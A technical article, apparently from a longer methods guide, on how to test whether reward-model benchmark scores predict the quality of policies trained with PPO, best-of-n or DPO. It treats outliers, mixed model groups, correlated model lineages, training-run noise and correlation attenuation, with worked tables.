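For the PPO experiment, the team trained 17 reward models, each on the Tulu mix (270,000 preference pairs), the Skywork mix (80,000 pairs), or both. It then used each reward model to train a policy with PPO, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT and using prompts from the Tulu mix. The outcome is the policy's average score on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

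| Model | Base model | Preference data | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu 8B RL | Both | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu 8B SFT | Both | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu 8B RL | Both | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 6 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
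| 8 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| 13 | Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
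| 15 | Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| 16 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Models 1 to 12 match the policy because they share its Tulu lineage and their training data include the prompts that PPO uses. The good ones, models 1 to 9, show the levelling off described earlier, with policies that all score between 59.5 and 60.7.

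Models 13 to 17 lack one of the two matches, and their policies are worse despite high benchmark scores. The clearest comparison is between model 2 and models 13 and 14, because the paper lists the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs for them, so only the base model differs. Models 13 and 14, which are based on Llama, score at least 4 points higher than model 2 on the benchmark, but their policies score about 5 points lower, and model 13 barely improves on the starting policy. The gap between the policies remained when the team repeated these runs with a smaller KL penalty.

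### Five correlations from the same table

The correlations below are new calculations from these published scores. The last two columns show selection regret and the average loss from a random choice, both in points on the PPO outcome.

| Pool | Models | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ | Regret | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 | −0.04 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Without model 12 | 16 | 0.21 | −0.25 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
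| Without models 10 to 12 | 14 | −0.72 | −0.72 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| Matched, good and weak | 12 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Matched and good | 9 | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

**Leverage** explains the fall from 0.72 to 0.21. When a straight line is fitted to the data, a point's leverage is how far the line moves at that point if the point's own outcome rises by 1. It depends only on how far the point's metric x is from the mean:

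leverage = 1/n + (x − mean of x)² / (sum of squared deviations of x)

Model 12 is 50.5 points below the mean, and the squared deviations of all 17 models add up to 5,256, so its leverage is 1/17 + 2,550/5,256 = 0.54. The average leverage is 0.12, because leverages in a pool always add up to 2. Model 12 also has by far the worst policy, so it alone accounts for 86% of the numerator of Pearson's r. Spearman's coefficient, which uses only ranks, is close to zero for the full pool.

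Fisher's interval doesn't reflect how much the correlation depends on a single model. For a correlation of 0.72 across 17 models, the interval runs from 0.36 to 0.89, yet removing model 12 lowers the correlation to 0.21. The formula assumes a normal distribution, and model 12 is much too far from the other 16 to fit that assumption.

**Restricted range** explains part of the fall in correlation from 0.88 among the twelve matched models to −0.26 among the nine good ones. Removing the three weak models reduces the standard deviation of the benchmark scores to 31% of what it was. By the formula in the previous section, this alone would lower a correlation of 0.88 to about 0.5.

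The rest of the fall occurs because the range formula assumes that the metric and the outcome follow the same straight line everywhere, and here they don't. The line through all twelve models predicts that going from model 9 to model 1 improves the policy by 5.5 points, but the policy gets 0.4 points worse. PPO in this setup may have little room to improve beyond 60 points, whichever good reward model supervises it. Nine models are too few to establish that the relationship is negative, since the interval for −0.26 is −0.79 to 0.49.

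**Mixed groups** produce the strong negative correlation of −0.72 among the 14 models that remain without the weak ones. These 14 form three groups:

| Group | Models | Average benchmark score | Average PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 60.6 | 60.1 |
| Skywork data only | 2 | 66.5 | 57.8 |
| Llama base | 3 | 71.4 | 55.6 |

The groups with higher benchmark scores have worse policies, and this difference between groups accounts for 93% of the negative covariance. When each score is measured from its group's average, the correlation is only −0.24. The harm comes from a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, and the mismatched models in this pool happen to score highly. The correlation of −0.72 therefore doesn't show that high benchmark scores harm policies.

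Mixing groups can also hide a relationship. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, a 2026 paper on language models for African languages, reports both errors in one dataset. It compared properties of a model's internal representations as predictors. One property had a correlation of 0.30 with the outcome when all languages were pooled, but 0.06 after controlling for language. Another went from −0.01 to −0.13 after the same control. Choosing between the two by the strength of their pooled correlations would have meant keeping the one that was the weaker predictor once language was controlled for.

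The correlation between the benchmark and best-of-n results for the same reward models depends much less on the choice of pool. It is 0.91 for all 17 models, 0.65 without the three weak ones, and 0.71 among the nine good matched models. A single model still has a large effect in the last group, where removing model 9 lowers the correlation to 0.35.

The original RewardBench has the same problem. Its correlation with PPO results is 0.81 across all 17 models and −0.81 without the three weak models. Including weak models also inflates the agreement between benchmarks. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and the human preference part of PPE for these 17 models. Without the three weak models, it is 0.46.

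### Screening and choosing need different pools

All five correlations are correct descriptions of their pools. Which one matters depends on the developer's decision.

The twelve matched models are the relevant pool for screening out broken reward models. A benchmark cut-off of 45 separates them perfectly, since the three models below it produced policies with at most 56.4 points and the nine above it produced policies with at least 59.5. The cut-off fails when the pool also includes the five mismatched models, which all pass it but produced policies below 59. The benchmark therefore detects a reward model that learned the wrong preferences, but not one that is unsuitable for the policy.

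This is an easy test of a screen because Model 12 scores far below the 25% expected from guessing. It has learned to score wrong answers higher, and nobody would release such a model. A harder test would include reward models that failed for ordinary reasons, such as too little data or a poor learning rate. The pool also has no models between 41.4 and 49.8, so it can't show where in that gap the cut-off should be.

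The correlation among the nine is the relevant one for choosing among good reward models, and it gives no reason to prefer a high scorer. Choosing the model with the highest benchmark score loses 0.9 points relative to the best choice, slightly more than choosing at random. In the full pool, the model with the highest benchmark score is model 13, and choosing it loses 6.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a random choice, even though the Pearson correlation is 0.72.

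The twelve matched models form 66 pairs, one of which is tied on the benchmark. The benchmark correctly orders all 30 pairs that include a weak model, but only 13 of the other 35 untied pairs.

Deutsch and colleagues found the same pattern in automatic scores for summaries. In one dataset, BERTScore had a Kendall correlation of 0.77 with human judgements across all pairs of systems, but 0.42 across the 20% of pairs with the closest scores. For pairs that differed by less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points, about the improvement a typical paper reports, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.08 in one dataset and zero in the other, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 across all pairs. They recommend reporting correlations for several sizes of gap, so that readers can find the one closest to the gap in their own comparison.

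### Outlier systems in machine translation

Machine translation researchers encountered problems with outliers several years before reward model benchmarks existed. Each year, the Conference on Machine Translation compares automatic scores with human ratings of the competing translation systems, usually 10 to 15 per language pair. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the 2019 results. For English to German translation, the automatic score YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 systems. The correlation fell to −0.01 when two systems that were much worse than the rest were removed.

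Outliers also made good and mediocre scores look alike. For the same language pair, BLEU, an old score that counts matching word sequences, had a correlation of 0.97, and the newer ESIM had 0.99. Without the two outliers, BLEU's correlation fell to 0.81 and ESIM's to 0.93.

An outlier can also lower a correlation. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor system, and removing that system changed the correlation from −0.77 to 0.13. In the Gujarati–English data, most metrics overrated a poor system, and reporting only the correlation without outliers would have hidden this failure. Mathur and colleagues therefore want researchers to report correlations both with and without outliers.

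They identify outliers from the human ratings alone, because a system with an unusual combination of rating and automatic score may be exactly the kind of error the study should reveal. Their rule has three steps:

1. Find the median rating, and the median distance of all ratings from it. Multiply the latter by 1.483, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation.
2. Divide each system's distance from the median rating by the result.
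3. Remove systems for which this ratio is greater than 2.5.

Medians work better here than the mean and standard deviation, which the outliers themselves distort.

For the 17 PPO results, the median is 59.5 and the median distance from it is 1.0, so the rule removes models 11, 12 and 13, which are more than 3.7 points from the median. Model 14, at 3.7 points, just stays in. The correlation among the remaining 14 models is −0.15. But model 13 has the highest benchmark score in the pool and one of the worst policies, so the rule removes the benchmark's largest error. The rule is meant for a single population with a few outliers. A pool made up of several groups needs to be divided by group, which the researchers can do before training from what they know about each model.

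Removing outliers doesn't make correlations from small pools reliable, either. Mathur and colleagues calculated correlations for German–English in groups of four systems with neighbouring ranks. BLEU had a correlation of 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. They conclude that they can't tell from the data whether automatic scores are less accurate for strong systems, because the correlation is unstable in any small group of similar systems. A correlation across the nine good reward models could be unstable for the same reason.

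### Public models, controlled recipes and corrupted labels

Researchers can download reward models, train their own, or damage some deliberately. Each method produces a different kind of pool.

Many developers choose from **public models**, so results for them are directly relevant. However, these models differ in base model, size, data and training method all at once, which makes it hard to explain why one produces a better policy. Technical limits also narrow the choice. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, because PPO is complicated to implement otherwise. This excluded models built on Qwen and Gemma, several of which were near the top of their leaderboard.

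Public models can also reveal whether developers have tuned their reward models to a well-known benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which they take as a possible sign of such tuning. A team that validates a metric only on its own models would miss this and could overestimate how well the metric works on a public leaderboard.

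**Controlled recipes** vary one or two ingredients and keep the rest the same, so researchers can trace a difference in policy quality to its cause. The comparison of models 2, 13 and 14 is possible only because the team trained all three. A controlled pool can still mislead if a single ingredient affects both the metrics and the policy results. *Nemotron-Cascade* trained reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each with the same policy and reinforcement learning recipe. The largest produced the best results on ArenaHard. In such a series, any metric that improves with size will correlate with the outcome, and so will the number of parameters itself. A metric is useful only if it predicts the outcome better than size does, or if it also predicts the outcome among models of the same size.

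Corrupting the training labels produces reward models of any desired quality with little extra effort. These models work well as anchors, which fix the low end of the scale, but they are poor substitutes for real candidates, whose errors are often systematic.

A sensible study combines three kinds of reward models. Public models or models trained with realistic recipes form the main pool, a few controlled pairs help explain the results, and two or three anchors test whether the metric can detect a broken model. The main correlation should not include the anchors.

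### Why four variants of one base model count as fewer than four

Reward models built on the same base model tend to share its strengths and errors. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct were unusually good at mathematics, whatever preference data they were trained on. In another experiment, reward models ranked responses from their own base model or its relatives higher than other reward models did. Two reward models built on the same base therefore provide less information than two unrelated ones.

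Survey statisticians use the design effect to calculate how much less. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to test prompts written from shared templates. If a sample of n consists of groups of m similar members, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation (the share of total variance that lies between groups), not Spearman's coefficient. With ten prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the effective sample size is about half the actual size.

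This version of the formula applies to an average. A correlation loses precision only if both the metric and the outcome are similar within groups, so ρ becomes the product of the two intraclass correlations. (This is exact when the true correlation is zero and approximate otherwise.) Suppose that the intraclass correlation is 0.8 for the metric and 0.7 for the outcome. The product is 0.56, and the effective number of reward models is as follows:

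| Pool | Reward models | Design effect | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 base models, one variant each | 12 | 1.00 | 12.0 |
| 6 base models, two variants each | 12 | 1.56 | 7.7 |
| 3 base models, four variants each | 12 | 2.68 | 4.5 |
| 3 base models, eight variants each | 24 | 4.92 | 4.9 |

With twelve independent reward models, an observed correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.91. If similarities among the models reduce the effective number of independent models to 4.5, the interval widens to about −0.6 to 0.99.

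Doubling the number of variants per base hardly helps, because the effective number for a single group cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) illustrates this limit with repeated judgements by the same language model. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the model with the most similar ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123. In the example above, the variants of each base model are equivalent to at most 1/0.56 = 1.8 independent reward models, so a team with money for more training runs would gain more by spending it on new base models.

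Under the same assumption, the pools from earlier sections are effectively much smaller. Three of the seven reward models behind the *R-Align* correlations come from Qwen3-8B and three from Qwen3-14B, which gives an effective number of 3.6. The six in *Personalized RewardBench* come from two families and would count as 2.8, which is too few for Fisher's interval because it requires more than three.

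The true intraclass correlations are usually unknown, and sharing preference data may matter more than sharing a base model. The RewardBench 2 paper gives the best score for each combination of five base models and three sets of preference data. In a simple analysis of these 15 scores, the preference data account for a little over half of the variance and the base model for about a quarter. This estimate is rough because there are so few groups, and it covers only benchmark scores, not PPO results. Still, it suggests that twelve reward models trained on the same preference data aren't independent either, even if their base models differ.

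Reward models from different developers aren't necessarily independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the same kind of formula to the errors of nine model judges from seven families and found that the panel was worth about two independent judges, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.44 between their errors. The paper also divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, a check that doesn't assume all pairs are equally similar. Researchers can calculate this for reward models from existing benchmark results. It measures shared errors on test items, so the result can't be used directly as the correlation in the formula, but it will expose near duplicates before the team trains any policies.

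Policies may be even more alike than the reward models that trained them. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) trained 20 policies from one starting model, each on a different automatic reward, such as vocabulary diversity or readability. The resulting changes in the policies' response probabilities varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. *PoEM* also combined policies trained with five smaller reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family to predict the policy that the family's 8-billion-parameter Llama model would produce. The combination was closer to the real policy than a second training run with the same 8-billion-parameter reward model was. A pool with all six reward models would therefore contain little more information than one with five. The policies in these experiments had only 0.6 billion parameters, so larger ones might differ more.

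Statistical corrections for related models exist, but they need many groups, and few validation studies have even ten lineages. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 groups for the usual correction. It notes that with 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal 5% error rate give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

Linguists have the same difficulty when they look for patterns across languages, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) describes how researchers in linguistics, biology and other fields first sampled unrelated cases and later developed methods that account for the family tree. For example, *Computational Typology* (2025) estimates one correlation between language families and another within them, which fits its data far better than treating the languages as independent.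 A dozen reward models are too few to estimate such correlations precisely, so it is more practical to select one reward model per lineage and add variants only where one of the study's questions is about them.

### Defining the population and reporting anchors

A correlation is an estimate for some population of reward models, so researchers should name that population before they choose the sample. Gehrmann argues that reward models reflect the policies of the organization that built them and can't really be compared with one another, which casts doubt on general benchmarks for them. Defining the population narrowly avoids much of this problem. A developer might have to choose among "reward models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained on general chat preferences, for use with PPO on a policy of the same lineage", but not among reward models in general.

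The pool should then cover the range of benchmark scores within which developers choose reward models. The 17 models with PPO results scored from 6.1 to 72.6, while the top 21 on the leaderboard in the RewardBench 2 paper scored from 72.5 to 84.1. The ranges barely overlap, so the PPO experiment gives almost no direct evidence about how to choose among the top models.

The following rules would prevent most of the problems described above:

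- List all eligible reward models and select from the list at random, or take one per lineage. Don't select by the metric under test.
- Decide in advance which models are candidates and which are anchors. An unexpectedly bad candidate stays in the main analysis.
- Report the correlation among candidates as the main result, with its interval, and the correlation with anchors next to it.
- If the candidates fall into groups, such as matched and mismatched lineages, report each group separately and the correlation after subtracting group averages.
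- Give the standard deviation of the metric in the pool, so that readers can compare it with the spread among the models they are considering.
- Publish a scatter plot and the score of every model, and state how far the correlation moves when each one is left out.

Among nine good reward models matched to the policy, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results was −0.26 (95% interval −0.79 to 0.49). Adding three models trained on flipped labels raised it to 0.88. Five models with a different lineage or different training prompts had higher benchmark scores than most of the nine, but all five produced worse policies.

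## How many training runs does each reward model need?

The calculations so far assume that a reward model always produces the same policy score. Repeating the training with the same reward model would change the score, because training and evaluation both involve random choices. This noise weakens the correlation between a metric and policy results. A team can reduce this noise by training several policies per reward model and averaging their scores, but it is usually better to spend those runs on additional reward models. The team still needs a few repeats to estimate the noise.

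### Five sources of noise in one score

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Changing the seed changes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data. These choices cause some of the noise in a policy's score, and evaluation causes the rest.

| Source of noise | What changes in a repeat | Error bar that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model training | Initial weights of the scoring layer, order of preference pairs | Spread across retrained reward models |
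| Policy training | Order of prompts, responses sampled during training | Spread across policy training seeds |
| Sampling at evaluation | The policy's answers to the same test prompts | Spread across repeated evaluations |
| Choice of test prompts | The questions in the test | Bootstrap over prompts |
| Judge or voters | Verdicts on the same answers | Repeated judging, bootstrap over votes |

If the policy answers each prompt once and a judge grades each answer once, random errors in answering and grading add to the differences between prompts. A bootstrap over prompts therefore captures these errors as well as the variation from the choice of prompts. It doesn't capture training noise, because every prompt goes to the same trained policy.

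Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy with each of five reward models, all with seed 42. A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters produced the best policy, which scored 0.643. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters were slightly more accurate on fixed responses, but their policies scored only 0.588 and 0.506. Xie and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't exactly predict usefulness in training. Their 95% intervals, such as 0.573 to 0.708 for the best policy, come from resampling 100 test prompts, so a second training run could fall outside them. They have separate evidence about the largest reward model, which gave almost the same high score to every response they checked and so left the policy little to learn from. But the 1.7-billion model's lead over the 4-billion one rests on a single training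 run with each.

Frick and colleagues' Arena intervals account for three of the five sources of variation, because each vote involved a new prompt, new answers and usually a different voter. They don't account for variation between DPO training runs, because the team ran DPO only once per reward model.

Some papers state these limits. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) notes that its intervals do not describe variation across training runs. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the spread of one set of repeated runs does not measure variation in the full pipeline, because those runs started from the same partly trained model.

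Whether the reward model's seed counts as noise depends on the claim. If researchers score a released reward model and train a policy with it, the seed affects both the metric's score and the policy's results, and a good metric should capture that effect. If the claim is about a recipe that other developers will use to train their own reward models, differences between seeds are noise, and researchers can measure them only by retraining the reward model with different seeds.

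### How much results vary between training runs

Reward models trained with different seeds can have similar accuracy but pick different responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. Validation accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Yet on two of the three tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses in best-of-16 more than half the time.

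Most developers start from an existing pretrained model, so their reward models differ less. Even so, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found substantial disagreement among ten reward models that shared a frozen language model and differed only in their scoring layers. Disagreement also depends on the subject. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), ten identically trained reward models scored the response pairs in RewardBench from 1 to 20. The gap between the better and the worse response varied across models with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for chat and 0.3 for reasoning.

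Recent measurements for policies come mostly from math problems with checkable answers. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), *QLPO* (2026) and *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) each repeated GRPO training three times for two model sizes.

| Study | Policy size (billions of parameters) | Standard deviation of the average score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 and 7 | 0.46 and 0.44 |
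| *QLPO* | 3 and 7 | 0.7 and 0.5 |
| *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* | 0.6 and 4 | 0.90 and 0.20 |

A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain. If the errors are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to six times it. The 0.20 in the table is probably too low, since the same runs had standard deviations of 1.0 to 5.1 points on the four individual tests. If the errors on those tests were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Pooling all six estimates gives a standard deviation of 0.6 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.0 if the noise is similar in every study.

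Scores on single tests vary more between training runs than averages over several tests do. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents designed the training of a 4-billion-parameter model, most per-subject standard deviations across three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, and the largest was 6.9. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used three independent runs to estimate a margin of error of 2 percentage points on the pass rate that training eventually approaches, then used it to judge whether other changes to the training recipe had a real effect.

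Occasionally a run fails in a way that a normal distribution wouldn't predict. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the run that scored 68.7, the model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. This was supervised fine-tuning, and policy training with a reward model may behave differently. But if a similar failure happened in a validation study with one run per reward model, it would be indistinguishable from the effect of a bad reward model.

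The effect of the seed can also depend on which checkpoint researchers report. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes two GRPO runs on grade-school mathematics. One peaked at 55.3% accuracy and ended 3.3 points lower, while the other reached its highest accuracy, 53.6%, at the last step. The first run therefore scores higher than the second when researchers compare best checkpoints but lower when they compare final ones.

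Answer length can vary even when accuracy is steady. In *QLPO*, average length had a standard deviation of about 12% across GRPO seeds. If the judge gives longer answers higher scores, this variation adds noise to the policy's score.

DPO may be less sensitive to seeds than reinforcement learning is. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated several training sequences with three seeds and found that DPO generally reduced variation. But the paper measured political agreement, so the finding may not carry over to answer quality.

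#### Noise from evaluation alone

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine finished models 20 times each without retraining them. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points on mathematics tests, with the most variation on AIME'24, which has only 30 questions. The upper figure is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Even so, many improvements that recent papers credited to reinforcement learning fell within the range of scores from the model before that training. Running the same model on different computer clusters also changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points.

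Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs on small tests, which cuts the sampling noise to about a third. This takes much less compute than retraining, so a team should do it before adding more training runs. In earlier work on reinforcement learning, Colas and colleagues (2018) applied power analysis to the number of training seeds, and Agarwal and colleagues (2021) criticized comparisons based on only a few runs.

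Researchers can isolate policy training noise by copying the design of *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that operate graphical interfaces. Its three GRPO runs started from the same checkpoint, and the policies always chose the most likely next token during evaluation, so all the variation came from training. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) trained policies with two public learned reward models and repeated every configuration four times.

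### Reliability and attenuation

Suppose that each measured score is a true value plus a random error. For a policy, the true value is the average over endless repeats. The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that comes from true values:

reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Reliability determines how much noise weakens a correlation, an effect called attenuation. A correlation is the covariance of two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the errors in the metric and the outcome are independent of each other and of the true values, they leave the covariance unchanged on average. They do increase the variance of each score, by a factor of 1/reliability, so each standard deviation grows by the square root of that factor. The result is

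observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric × reliability of outcome)

For example, if the true correlation is 0.8, the metric's reliability is 0.95 and the outcome's reliability is 0.6, the correlation in a large study would be 0.8 × √(0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.60.

#### Nine Arena scores

In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the Arena scores of the nine policies have a standard deviation of 17.4 points (variance 304). The published intervals imply a standard error of about 4.7 points (variance 22). If we count only the noise from voting, the reliability of the scores is 1 − 22/304 = 0.93. Doubling the number of votes would raise it only to 0.96.

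Noise from DPO training would lower this figure, but one run per reward model isn't enough to measure by how much. The table shows some possibilities.

| Standard deviation across DPO runs (Arena points) | Reliability | Expected correlation if the true one is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 15 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

On the usual scale, a difference of ten Arena points moves the win rate between two policies from 50% to only 51.4%. The team could have measured the training noise without collecting more votes by training two policies per reward model and giving each half the votes. The average of the two policies' scores would have had the same voting error as one policy's score with all the votes, and the gap between them would have shown how much DPO runs differ.

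#### Nine PPO scores

In the RewardBench 2 experiment, the nine good reward models that match the policy produced PPO results between 59.5 and 60.7. The standard deviation of these results is 0.39 points, including any noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, reliability would be 0.41, and at 0.4 points it would be zero. The GRPO studies above suggest noise of about 0.6 points, although they used different tests.

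Two pairs of reward models in the experiment give a rough estimate of the noise. Malik and colleagues list the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs for models 4 and 7, and likewise for models 13 and 14. They don't describe either pair as a repeat, but they mention training with several seeds. The PPO results differ by 0.8 points in the first pair and 1.3 in the second. The difference between two equally noisy scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of one score, so these results suggest a standard deviation of about 0.8 points per score, which is twice the spread of the nine scores. Some of this may reflect real differences between the two reward models in a pair.

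The order of these nine policies may therefore be mostly due to chance. If so, their correlation of −0.26 with the benchmark is weak evidence about the benchmark. If the PPO scores were pure noise, about a quarter of such studies would find a correlation of −0.26 or lower.

Best-of-16 results for the same reward models look much more reliable. The identical recipes differ by 0.6 and 0.7 points, while the nine scores have a standard deviation of 1.7, which gives a reliability of roughly 0.93. The benchmark correlates at 0.71 with best-of-16 results among these nine reward models, and the difference in noise could explain part of the gap between the two correlations.

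Reliability also depends on how widely scores vary across the pool, so a value from a wide pool doesn't apply to a narrow one. If noise of 0.8 points also applied to all twelve matched models, including the three trained on flipped labels, the reliability of their PPO scores would be 0.98.

### How to divide 24 training runs

Suppose that a team can afford 24 policy training runs. The true correlation is 0.7, the metric has almost no noise, and a single run has a reliability of 0.6. Averaging k runs per reward model raises the reliability to

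k × 0.6 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.6)

The expected correlation is then 0.7 times the square root of this reliability. The standard error on Fisher's scale is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of reward models, not the number of runs.

| Design | Reliability | Expected correlation | Fisher z | Standard error | z / standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 models, one run each | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 2.8 | 80% |
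| 12 models, two runs each | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 2.1 | 56% |
| 8 models, three runs each | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.7 | 39% |

Going from one run to two raises the correlation by 12%, but halving the number of models raises the standard error by 53%. Using more models is better even when runs are very noisy. When reliability is close to zero, a second run nearly doubles it, which raises the correlation by at most 41%, and halving the number of models always raises the standard error by more than that. Repeats help less because they only make existing points more precise, while another reward model adds new information about the relationship between metric and outcome.

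Noise also increases the sample sizes calculated earlier. Detecting a correlation of 0.7 with 80% power takes about 14 reward models without noise and about 24 with a reliability of 0.6.

#### When repeats are the better choice

The calculation assumes that the team can find 24 reward models that differ from one another. If only eight eligible models exist, doing three runs with each instead of one increases the power from 27% to 39%. Close variants don't count as different models, because adding one helps little more than repeating a run with a model already in the study.

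Repeats are also better when the claim concerns two particular reward models. *R-Align*, for example, compares training a reward model on labels only with training it on labels and reasons. Adding other reward models would not make that comparison more certain. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, detecting a true difference of 1 point with 80% power takes about six runs for each model.

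Training with the same seeds for both reward models can reduce the number of runs needed. *The Illusion of Diversity* trained GRPO and a new method with three shared seeds. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the new method's advantage was 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points. The standard deviation of these differences was 0.26, but it would have been about 0.6 if the scores had varied independently. Three pairs can't establish how much shared seeds help in general, and two reward models may respond differently to the same seed, but sharing seeds takes no extra computation. Researchers should still use more than one seed, because a result could depend on which seed they chose.

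### Repeating a few of the models

With 24 reward models and one run each, a team gets the best test of whether the metric predicts anything, but it can't estimate how reliable the outcomes are. If the correlation is low, the metric may be poor or the outcomes may be too noisy, and the team can't tell which from the data.

A compromise is to train policies with 18 reward models and repeat six of them. Under the assumptions above, the ratio of z to its standard error falls from 2.8 to about 2.5 and the power from 80% to 69%. In return, the six pairs give an estimate of the noise:

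variance of errors in one run = sum of squared differences within pairs / (2 × number of pairs)

This estimate of the noise's standard deviation will be rough. Its 95% interval runs from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate with six pairs, and from 0.72 to 1.65 times with twelve. Repeating the training run once for each of six reward models is better than repeating it six times for one model, since some reward models may produce more variable policies than others.

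The team should choose which models to repeat before it sees any results, ideally at random. If it repeats only the runs with surprising results, the new scores will tend to be less extreme, and replacing the scores of only those models would bias the results toward what the team expected. The team should also decide in advance how to handle failed runs, and publish the score of every run. If the claim is about recipes, each repeat must start with retraining the reward model.

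### Correcting a correlation for noise

Researchers can turn the attenuation formula around to estimate the true correlation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of metric × reliability of outcome)

If the outcome reliability is 0.6 and the metric is noise-free, dividing an observed correlation of 0.54 by √0.6 ≈ 0.775 gives a corrected correlation of 0.70. The correction adds no evidence that the metric works. With 24 reward models, the interval for 0.54 is 0.18 to 0.78, and dividing both ends by 0.775 widens it to 0.23 to 1.00. Uncertainty about the reliability widens it further. If the estimate of 0.6 came from six pairs, the real reliability could be above 0.8 or close to zero.

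When reliability is low, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the corrected correlation. In Frick and colleagues' data, accuracy on all human preference pairs correlated at 0.71 with Arena scores. Correcting for voting noise alone gives 0.74. Assuming a further 10 points of training noise gives 0.92, and assuming 12 gives 1.06, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. Without repeated DPO runs to measure the training noise, a researcher could justify almost any corrected value from 0.74 to 1.

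The formula also fails if the errors in the metric and the outcome are related. Suppose the metric and the judge use the same prompts, and some of these prompts happen to favour the same reward models in both. This shared error has already raised the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further.

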